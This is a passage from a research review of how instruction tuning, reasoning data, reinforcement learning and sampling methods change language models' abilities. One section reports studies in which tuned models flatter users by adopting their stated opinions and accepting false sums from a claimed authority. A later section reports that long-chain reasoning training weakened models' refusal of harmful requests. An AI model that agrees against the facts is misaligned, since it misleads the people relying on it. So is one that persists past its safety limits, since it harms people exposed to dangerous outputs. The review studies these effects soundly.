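The most direct comparison of FLAN's reasoning data with other tuning data comes from Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*. They tuned LLaMA 13B, a base model from Meta, separately on each of 12 datasets. One contained 100,000 examples from FLAN's reasoning data. Another was a sample of the same size from all of Flan 2022, only a small part of which was reasoning data. The 12 also included Super-Natural Instructions, which consists mostly of short answers, and ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots.

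| Test | Base model | Reasoning data | Flan 2022 sample | Super-Natural Instructions | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, chains | 14.5 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K, direct | 7.0 | 12.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| BBH, chains | 39.3 | 41.9 | 40.8 | 4.5 | 40.4 |
| BBH, direct | 37.1 | 38.7 | 41.7 | 9.4 | 23.1 |
| MMLU, zero-shot | 42.3 | 44.2 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 49.3 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | 43.2 | 47.8 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 30.5 |
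| HumanEval (programming, ten attempts) | 28.6 | 23.7 | 16.8 | 12.9 | 34.1 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | not tested | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 70.5 |

The only large gain from reasoning data was in mathematics. The rise of 25.5 points is far too large to be due to chance, even though the test used only 200 questions and a score of 40% therefore has a standard error of about 3.5 points. However, the test, GSM8K, is one of FLAN's reasoning datasets, so it was not a held-out task. Training on ShareGPT nearly doubled the base model's score without FLAN's reasoning data, perhaps because chatbots often explain their answers step by step.

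The gain in exam knowledge did not depend on reasoning data, which raised the zero-shot MMLU score by 1.9 points, compared with 8.3 for the Flan sample and 7.4 for Super-Natural Instructions. On LLaMA 7B, the reasoning data added 10.3 points, but the other two datasets added more. On TyDiQA, which tests reading in many languages, the reasoning data added 4.6 points and Super-Natural Instructions added 7.0. These comparisons are not fully controlled, because the datasets contain different questions, but nothing in them suggests that the rationales caused either gain.

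Programming scores fell after training on each of the three academic collections, and fell least with reasoning data. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the loss of 4.9 points could be chance, although LLaMA 7B lost 4.8 points on the same test. The collections' responses are mostly short, averaging between 31 and 53 tokens, and the BLOOM experiments described earlier showed that training on short responses can make a model end its programs too early.

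Tuning on Super-Natural Instructions produced a much clearer case of a model losing the format. On BBH, LLaMA 7B improved from 32.2% to 37.4% with direct answers, but fell from 33.0% to 3.3% when the prompt asked for chains of thought. Both tests used the same questions and the same tuned model, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. The scoring program would have accepted a bare answer, so the model was probably producing something between a bare answer and a full chain, such as a sentence of explanation with no conclusion. At 13 billion parameters, both scores collapsed.

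In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 chooses between a model's response and one from an older OpenAI model. Models trained on the FLAN collections all won 6% of comparisons or fewer, while the model trained on ShareGPT won 70.5%. But win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in a response, so much of the gap may reflect length. Doing well on school mathematics did not make GPT-4 more likely to prefer a model's ordinary replies.

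Training on reasoning data also reduced toxic output, a gain with little obvious connection to reasoning. When prompts invited hateful text, the base model's output was toxic 82.6% of the time, compared with 43.9% after training on reasoning data and 61.4% after training on the Flan sample. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 23.6% to 35.5%, about the same as with the Flan sample. On the toxicity test, Wang and colleagues gave the tuned models a chat format and the base model the raw prompts, which may explain part of the drop from the base model but not the difference between the two tuned models.

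Tuning helped stronger base models less. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA models on a mixture of seven datasets, including FLAN's reasoning data. MMLU scores rose by 13.3 points at 7 billion parameters but by only 0.5 at 65 billion. On BBH with chain-of-thought prompting, the smallest model gained 5.5 points, while the largest lost 3.7.

### Medical knowledge

Medicine was an early test of whether Flan-PaLM's gains carried over to a specialised subject. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) compares PaLM with Flan-PaLM on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with a few solved examples in each prompt. MedQA follows the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA uses entrance exams from India. Each PubMedQA question comes with the summary of a research paper and is answered yes, no or maybe.

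| Test | 8B, untuned | 8B, tuned | 62B, untuned | 62B, tuned | 540B, untuned | 540B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 25.7 | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.1 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| MedMCQA | 26.7 | 34.5 | 43.4 | 46.2 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| PubMedQA | 34.0 | 67.6 | 57.8 | 77.2 | 55.0 | 79.0 |

At the largest size, instruction tuning added only one or two points on the exams, which require the model to recall medical facts. It added 24 points on PubMedQA, where the prompt contains the evidence. The untuned 540-billion-parameter model did slightly worse there than the 62-billion-parameter one, so its low score probably did not come from a lack of medical knowledge. Tuning probably made the model better at judging a passage and choosing one of the permitted answers, much as the first FLAN experiments had found for natural language inference.

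Chain-of-thought prompting did not help either, even though the training mixture included reasoning data. With a single chain of thought per question, Flan-PaLM 540B scored the same as with direct answers on MedQA (60.3%), but its scores fell from 56.5% to 53.6% on MedMCQA and from 79.0% to 77.2% on PubMedQA.

The model's best-known medical result, 67.6% on MedQA, came from generating 11 chains and taking the most common answer. Compared with using a single chain, voting added 7.3 points on MedQA and 4.0 on MedMCQA but lowered the PubMedQA score by 2.0. The MedQA result beat the previous record by 17.3 points in 2022. Google's Med-PaLM 2 soon surpassed it with 86.5%, according to *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025).

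Agreement among chains also gave a rough measure of confidence. The researchers generated 41 chains per question and withheld the model's answer when too few of them agreed. With answers to 45% of the MedQA questions withheld, the model got 82.5% of the rest right, so low agreement among Flan-PaLM's chains was a useful sign that an answer was more likely to be wrong. Without the same test on PaLM, this doesn't show that tuning improved calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

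Exam scores were a poor guide to the quality of longer answers. Clinicians judged Flan-PaLM's answers to 140 questions from the public and found 61.9% in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% for answers written by other clinicians. The researchers then used 40 questions with answers by clinicians to make Med-PaLM through prompt tuning, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Med-PaLM also reached 92.9%. Only one clinician rated each answer, but the improvement is large. Such a small amount of training is unlikely to have supplied the medical knowledge needed, so Flan-PaLM more likely already contained much of that knowledge and had not learned to write this kind of answer.

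### Agreement with users

Instruction tuning can also strengthen behavior that nobody intended to train. Wei, Huang and colleagues gave PaLM and Flan-PaLM questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no agreed answer. Each question came with a short biography that revealed the user's opinion. Flan-PaLM 8B repeated that opinion 26.0% more often than PaLM 8B, and tuning increased agreement with the user at every model size they tested. Without the biographies, the models did not favor the answers that would have matched the user's opinion.

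The researchers suggest that the tuning data doesn't teach models to distinguish a user's opinion from an instruction. Another possibility is that a small base model often fails to match the opinion to the right lettered option, and tuning may raise agreement partly by improving this skill. Wei and colleagues mention the same skill as a possible reason why larger models agree more.

The researchers next used 2,500 obviously wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt asked about a sum without giving the user's opinion, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected it almost every time. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to accept it. An inability to recognize the sums as wrong can't explain that change. But the researchers ran this test only on tuned models, so it doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from tuning.

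A different training mixture largely removed the problem in the larger models. Wei and colleagues turned 17 language datasets into true and false claims and attached a random user opinion to each. They discarded claims that the model could not already judge correctly, because a model that doesn't know the answer can't learn that the answer is independent of the user's opinion. After 1,000 training steps on a mixture of five parts new data to one part original instruction data, agreement with the user on the opinion questions fell by between 4.7% and 10.0%. The larger models also rejected the false sums almost every time, although the new data contained no mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model, however, accepted every false sum.

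The remedy shows that agreement depends on what the tuning data rewards, but not whether FLAN's reasoning data raised or lowered it. Neither the questions nor the new training examples asked for reasoning. Finding out would require a version of Flan-PaLM tuned without reasoning data.

### The price of specialising in mathematics

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, gave up breadth for better mathematics. They had an OpenAI model write 40 solutions to each of the 7,000 training questions in GSM8K, kept the roughly 130,000 solutions with correct answers, and trained Flan-T5 further on them. Some training examples included a chain of thought and others only the answer, and both kinds came with and without solved problems in the prompt. The table gives accuracy before and after this training.

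| Flan-T5 size | GSM8K | MultiArith (arithmetic) | BBH, direct | BBH, chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0 → 13.4 | 7.0 → 29.7 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
| 760 million | 6.9 → 20.2 | 13.0 → 38.5 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 24.0 → 42.3 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 51.7 → 63.0 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

Performance also improved on arithmetic datasets that were not in the new training data, except that the 11-billion-parameter model lost 4.1 points on SVAMP. But performance on BBH collapsed almost completely. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a shift of a small model's limited capacity from general abilities to mathematics.

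The BBH scores suggest a simpler problem. Guessing among the permitted answers would give at least 21.7%, as shown earlier, so a model that scores zero is almost certainly not answering in the required form. It may have learned to treat every question as arithmetic and finish with a number. The timing supports this explanation, because BBH accuracy with chains had already reached zero at the first check, after 10,000 examples for the 3-billion-parameter model, while accuracy in mathematics was still rising gradually. The models may also have lost some real ability, but these scores can't show how much.

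Reasoning data does not always have this effect. LLaMA 13B kept its BBH score after training on FLAN's reasoning data, which covers science, common sense and textual inference as well as mathematics. When Wei and colleagues trained models to reduce sycophancy, using a mixture that was one sixth original instruction data, MMLU and BBH scores changed by between −1.6 and +0.6 points. The models and methods differ, but both results suggest that the narrowness of Fu and colleagues' data caused much of the damage. Fu and colleagues did not try training on direct answers alone or mixing in general tasks, either of which would have helped to test this.

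Their results also show that specialised training can quickly make up for a lack of general tuning. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 solved 13.5% of their GSM8K validation problems and the untuned T5 solved 0.7%. After training on the same mathematics data, Flan-T5 solved 23.8% and T5 solved 20.6%, so Flan-T5's lead shrank from about 13 percentage points to three.

### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

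By 2025, developers could also train models to reason with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and training makes the ones that reach a correct answer more likely. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this with supervised tuning, using the same 47,000 mathematics problems and the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, for both. They trained two supervised versions, one on solutions that a larger Qwen3 model wrote in thinking mode and the other on solutions written with thinking off.

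| Test | Base model | Supervised, thinking | Supervised, no thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
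| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning transfers well to other abilities, while supervised tuning often makes models lose them. The pattern also appears in models that other developers released. In their main comparison, all nine supervised models did worse than their base models on tasks that need little reasoning, while four of the five trained with reinforcement learning did better.

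Some of the changes are too large to be changes in ability. In HaluEval, the model has to tell true content from false, so guessing should score about 50%. A score of 2.3% must come mostly from answers the scoring program rejected. The base model's 35.7% suggests it had the same problem to a lesser degree. On CoQA, a long response may contain the right answer and still fail to match the short reference. These two tests account for much of the supposed forgetting.

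Answer format can exaggerate gains too. The base model scored 10.7% on the planning test, lower than guessing would give on ordinary multiple-choice questions, and all three kinds of training raised the score above 65%. On the other three reasoning tests outside mathematics, the base model averaged 36.6%, the supervised model with thinking 37.5%, and the model trained with reinforcement learning 46.2%. Supervised tuning on long reasoning therefore transferred much less than it first appears, and a loss in programming offset its gain in science.

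The two supervised versions help show which losses came from long reasoning. Instruction following fell by about 27 points with thinking and 28 without, so long reasoning can't be the main cause. On MC-TACO, accuracy fell by 29.5 points with thinking and only 1.6 without, so long reasoning is a much more likely cause there. However, this comparison isn't the fair control described above, because solutions written with thinking off can still contain reasoning steps.

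Part of reinforcement learning's advantage may also come from its lower learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the parameters. The rate was 50 times higher for supervised tuning. Huan and colleagues measured how far each model's token probabilities had moved from the base model's, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. On IFEval, the divergence was 0.283 for the supervised version without thinking and 0.019 after reinforcement learning. Smaller changes make forgetting less likely, but the experiment doesn't show whether the changes were smaller because of the method or the learning rate.

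Huan and colleagues also trained the same base model on a broader set of 232,000 examples that included business, chemistry and other subjects. The supervised version again got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, while a version trained with reinforcement learning improved. Narrow data may explain much of Flan-T5's collapse, but it can't fully explain the supervised model's decline.

### Instruction following and refusal in 2026

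*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) cites earlier work in which training a model to write thoughts before answering improved general instruction following, and other work in which reasoning made models less likely to follow instructions. A chain of thought can help a model keep track of several requirements, but it can also distract the model from a simple one, such as a length limit.

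The content of the reasoning appears to matter. *ImpRIF* (2026) compares direct answers with two kinds of written reasoning on complex instructions. Reasoning through how an instruction's requirements depend on one another improved results. A fixed template of restating the problem, analysing its constraints, planning and checking helped an 8-billion-parameter model but not a 4-billion-parameter one. Reasoning about the instruction itself is a more plausible way to improve instruction following than more practice in mathematics.

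The source of the reasoning also matters. According to *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), models tuned on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1-0528 reached a lower training loss than models tuned on reasoning by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but did worse on reasoning benchmarks. Filtering out DeepSeek solutions that often branched into new approaches improved the average over five benchmarks by 3.6%. A comparison that changes both the source and the amount of reasoning therefore can't isolate the effect of either.

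A loss of skill can go unnoticed if the test resembles the training data. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) examines ways to make models follow instructions about the reasoning itself. Each baseline method left the model either poor at following such instructions or worse at mathematics. Most methods barely changed accuracy on problems from sources used in training. The loss in one of the supervised models appeared only on a separate set of 400 olympiad-level problems.

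Among behaviors outside reasoning, refusal has come closest to being tested with a fair control. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes tuning three base models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, on mathematics with long chains of thought. A second version of the data had the same questions and final solutions without the chains. Training with chains improved reasoning in other subjects but consistently weakened refusal on HEx-PHI, a test of harmful requests. Training without chains weakened refusal much less, so the mathematics and the further tuning cannot explain most of the loss.

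The researchers suspect that training on long chains of thought makes models more persistent. A model that has learned to look for another approach whenever it gets stuck may also look for a way around its own reluctance to answer. If so, the same habit could help with a difficult proof and cause harm when a request is dangerous.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the reasoning chains in ordinary responses but removed them from refusals. The effects varied between models, and the smallest Qwen3 model's reasoning score fell from 44.0% to 42.0%. The researchers suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may have disrupted its reasoning, but they did not test that explanation.

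The length of the chains could also explain the weaker refusals. Both versions of the data have the same questions and solutions, but the version with chains has far more target tokens, so training on it may have moved the models further from their starting point. Comparing the two versions after equal numbers of target tokens would help separate the effect of a habit of persistence from the effect of more training.

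## Signs of reasoning in base models before any tuning

If tuning only brings out an ability the base model already has, other methods should bring it out too. Researchers have tried four: making the model start its answer differently, putting a few examples in the prompt, sampling many answers to the same question, and changing the model's internal activations. All four uncover some reasoning that doesn't appear in ordinary use. How much they uncover depends heavily on the model and the problem, and the training data of several supposedly untuned models probably already included instructions or worked solutions.

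### Different first tokens

Under greedy decoding, a model always writes its most probable next token. For a mathematics question, that token often begins an answer without any reasoning. To see where other first tokens led, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave untuned models a question formatted only with "Q:" and "A:", took the ten most probable first tokens, and let the model continue greedily from each one.

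One GSM8K problem asks for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of the full price. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM 2 answered $60. When it started with its tenth-ranked first token instead, it wrote out the calculation and reached the correct answer, $64.

To choose among the ten responses without knowing the correct answer, Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence in each final answer. They took the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position in the answer, then averaged the gaps. The average gap was 0.994 for the $64 answer and 0.029 for the greedy one. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the most confident response contained a chain of thought.

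On GSM8K as a whole, this method raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM 2 from 34.8% to 63.2%. The instruction-tuned version scored only slightly higher, at 67.8%, but it used greedy decoding, which produces one response, while the base model's answer was chosen from ten. The results for Mistral 7B allow a fairer comparison, because Wang and Zhou used both methods on the base and instruction-tuned versions. The table gives accuracy in percent. The year-parity test asks whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year.

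| Test | Base, greedy | Tuned, greedy | Base, ten openings | Tuned, ten openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9 | 31.2 | 25.1 | 38.2 |
| MultiArith | 14.3 | 37.8 | 45.7 | 66.5 |
| Year parity | 35.0 | 62.2 | 66.0 | 73.5 |

Trying ten openings shrinks the tuned model's lead from 27 points to 8 on year parity and from 21 to 13 on GSM8K, but only from 24 to 21 on MultiArith. Trying more openings raises f, the share of answers with a chain of thought in the earlier formula, for both the base and tuned models. The remaining lead on arithmetic suggests that tuning also made Mistral's chains more accurate.

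The method works best on short problems. When PaLM 2 had to track a coin through two possible flips, accuracy rose from 70% to 94%. With four possible flips, it rose only from 48% to 55%, which is close to guessing. Wang and Zhou found that correct chains were common on problems with one or two steps but scarce on those with three or more. The model lost track of the coin, or did arithmetic from left to right regardless of the order of operations. They conclude that worked examples in a prompt do more to teach the model on such tasks. However, searching through ten openings can't prove that an ability is absent, since a good chain might need a different choice after the opening.

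### Three fixed examples

Prompting can improve accuracy more than searching through alternative openings to the response. On GSM8K, the same PaLM 2 base model reached 75.1% when instructed to reason step by step, but Mistral reached only 17.5% with that instruction.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested whether a prompt could replace tuning. They wrote one prompt of about 1,000 tokens, containing a description of a helpful assistant and three questions with polished answers. They placed it before each of 1,000 varied requests, and OpenAI models rated the responses out of five for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

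With this prompt, the Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63 and its tuned version 4.44. The Llama 2 70B base model averaged 4.74 and its chat version 4.67. The Llama 2 7B base model averaged 4.33, slightly below its chat version's 4.47, but it had averaged only 2.90 without the examples in the prompt.

These results are good for conversation, but they are weak evidence about reasoning. The examples imitate ChatGPT's style, which the judging models may have favored. The prompted base models, like the tuned open models, remained weak at mathematics and programming, and Lin and colleagues accept that those skills may still require tuning.

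In their other experiment, Lin and colleagues measured what tuning changes. They took a tuned model's response and, at each position, gave the base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. For Llama 2 7B, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "However" or "Thank", and the differences were larger near the start of a response. They infer that tuning mainly teaches style, while the knowledge comes from the base model.

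Counting tokens can understate the effect of tuning, though, because the base model in this test continues text that the tuned model has already started. Suppose tuning changes only the first token of the response to the baker's problem, from "15" to "Four", and the base model would choose the same tokens for the rest of the 25-token chain. The two models then match on 96% of tokens, but only the tuned model reasons when each writes its own response from the start.

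### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers can also ask a base model the same question many times and see whether it ever succeeds. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ chance, or about 92%, of solving the problem at least once in 50 attempts. In practice, researchers draw a larger number of samples n, count the m correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

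$$1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

They then average over the problems in the test. Two models can switch places on this average as k grows. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems 5% of the time, while a trained model always solves six and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 60% and the base model 5%. With 50 attempts, the trained model still scores 60%, but the base model scores 92%.

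In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning and found this kind of reversal in real models. The table shows percentage scores for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B over the course of one such training run. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level problems, and the ones used here were not in the training set.

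| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training more than doubled accuracy on the first attempt, but the trained model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the base model. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and another trained version of it solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but does not give it new ones.

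A model could reach some correct answers by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniformly random guessing would have about a 23% chance of producing the answer to a given problem at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. On AIME, the same was true of five out of six problems, excluding one unclear case.

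The GSM8K check is reassuring, but the AIME check covers very few problems and its standard was not strict. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later uses 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel, so the final answer is correct. The method is sound, but many teachers would deduct marks for the errors.

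Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on programming tests, which are harder to pass by luck. But the models they started with had already been instruction-tuned, so the results provide little evidence about base models.

The paper also compares the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek tuned on long solutions written by its much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The tuned version clearly outperformed the base model at every number of attempts. FLAN's reasoning data also consists of solutions written by someone else, so training on it is more like this case than like reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own attempts. Evidence that reinforcement learning only elicits abilities therefore doesn't carry over to reasoning data, which can contain methods the base model would never have produced.

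### When longer training builds something new

Other researchers also dispute the conclusion about reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model misses even after extensive sampling. It is hard to tell from such results whether the base model could not produce a solution or did so only very rarely.

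In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial language in which a program can check every reasoning step. For example, the rules might shorten "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a". They trained a small model from scratch on random chains of such steps, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right symbol. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have taken more than the 256 tokens allowed.

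The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for instance by shortening "bae" to "a" in one step, although its pretraining data had shown only single rules.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, after teaching it the individual steps. At four levels of difficulty with 40 problems each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a shortcut that neither stage of training had required, and did so correctly on seven of nine circuits.

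The starting model could perform every individual step, and it failed at least partly because its solutions were too long for the token limit. Even so, the trained model learned procedures that the starting model almost never produced, so training did more than help it find old solutions faster.

The shortcuts emerged only when the pretraining data often showed several shortening steps in a row. Control data with about as many shortening steps, but fewer in a row, did not produce the shortcuts reliably. Yue and colleagues tested school and competition mathematics. Qwen may already have learned most of the useful procedures for these problems in pretraining, which could explain why they saw so little that was new.

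These results also show that the idea of a latent ability is vague. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts can solve it in principle, but it fails in normal use. Even random text would contain a correct solution given enough attempts. Pass@k measures how rare successes are, but researchers still have to decide how rare they can be before "latent" stops being a useful description.

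### Making probable solutions more probable

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model favor the best solutions it can already produce, a better sampling method might achieve the same result. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised the probability of each complete response to a power α, usually 4, and sampled from the resulting distribution. This makes likely responses even more likely relative to others.

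Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose that responses beginning with A have one possible continuation, with a total probability of 0.40, and that responses beginning with B have three, each with a total probability of 0.20. At α = 2, a low temperature squares the probabilities of the first tokens, which gives A a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.60² = 0.36, so B is more likely. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete response and then adds the squares, which gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.20² = 0.12, so A is more likely. Power sampling therefore favors openings that lead to one very probable solution over openings that lead to many less probable ones.

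A program can't list all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximated the distribution. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to its probability. This method generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500.

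| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

Power sampling, which requires no training, came within four points of reinforcement learning for the two Qwen models. But lowering the temperature alone produced more than half of the gain from reinforcement learning. Over that low-temperature baseline, reinforcement learning added 9.5 and 11.2 points, while power sampling added 5.8 and 7.8. The result for Phi is less informative because that model had already gone through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning hardly improved it.

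Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on AIME problems using Qwen3 base models, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. It brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling, while reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in three base models, partly because their baseline already used a lower temperature.

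They then ran the 4-billion-parameter base model alongside its trained version. The base model generated the response, but the program used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and the average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. Changing a small share of tokens can therefore greatly change a response, which is the weakness in the token counts by Lin and colleagues.

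The experiment also tested the effect of the opening word alone. The trained model always began with "Alright". Making the base model do the same raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, though accuracy in repeated runs of the unchanged base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

The base model could evidently write most of a good solution itself but needed help at certain points. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Sample Where You Struggle*, that power sampling departs from ordinary sampling mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain. In the side-by-side experiment, the help came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and that training may be what taught it which token to write at those points. The high recovery rate therefore doesn't show that the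 base model already had the whole ability.

### Steering a model from inside

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. Researchers can steer the model by adding a fixed vector to these lists as it writes. If a vector taken from a tuned model makes the base model reason well, the base model may already have had the ability and lacked only the signal to use it. Venhoff and colleagues argue for this view in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). According to Zhang and colleagues, Venhoff's team found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use behaviors that base models already have, such as checking and backtracking.

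Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, broke down the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into thousands of features and tracked how they changed during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Adding those features to the starting model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%.

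The apparently complete recovery from steering was mostly a change in presentation, because the score required the answer to appear inside particular markers. Steering raised the share of responses with the markers from 9% to 60%, but accuracy changed only modestly when Du and colleagues ignored the format. A further 2,000 training steps did improve the reasoning, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, so the experiment does not directly test a base model.

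Du and colleagues sampled repeatedly from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model without instruction tuning. They chose 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved all 29 at least once when given 64 attempts at each, and on average 23.5% of its attempts succeeded.

Steering might also add the ability it is supposed to reveal, since the direction comes from somewhere else. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, show how an experiment can rule this out, although for facts rather than reasoning. They trained a small model on invented facts in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". The model could complete those sentences almost perfectly but got none of the capitals right from the list-style prompt "Capital of X:".

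Adding one direction to the activations just before the answer raised accuracy on the list prompts to 92%. A direction derived from facts about birth years raised it to 91%. That second direction could not have contained the names of the capitals, so the model must have stored them already. Replacing the activations with random ones of the same size had no effect.

This control is harder to apply to reasoning. Jang and colleagues knew which facts the model had learned because they had put them there, but nobody has a list of the methods a base model picked up from web text. A direction taken from a reasoning model might switch on a method the base model already had, or it might supply part of that method.

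Training worked as well as steering. Jang and colleagues first trained a model on several styles of request about other facts. It then answered the list prompts correctly for 98% of new capitals that it had seen only in full sentences. A model can thus learn how to respond to a kind of request separately from the content of the response. Reasoning data might work the same way, by teaching a model to answer with steps that it could already write.

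### What an "untuned" model has already learned

Tests on a base model can show that an ability existed before tuning, but not whether it came from ordinary text or from explicit training at an earlier stage. For example, Olmo 3 Base's training included worked reasoning, so it would not be surprising if the model produced a chain of thought.

*Select and Improve* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a small scale. The study first tuned models to solve problems by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method at random, and then applied reinforcement learning. On harder problems, the models taught one method stalled at about 60% and 50% accuracy, while the model taught both kept improving because it learned to choose the right method for each problem. Someone who saw only the reinforcement learning could correctly say that it elicited a latent ability, but would not know that the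 earlier tuning had explicitly taught that ability.

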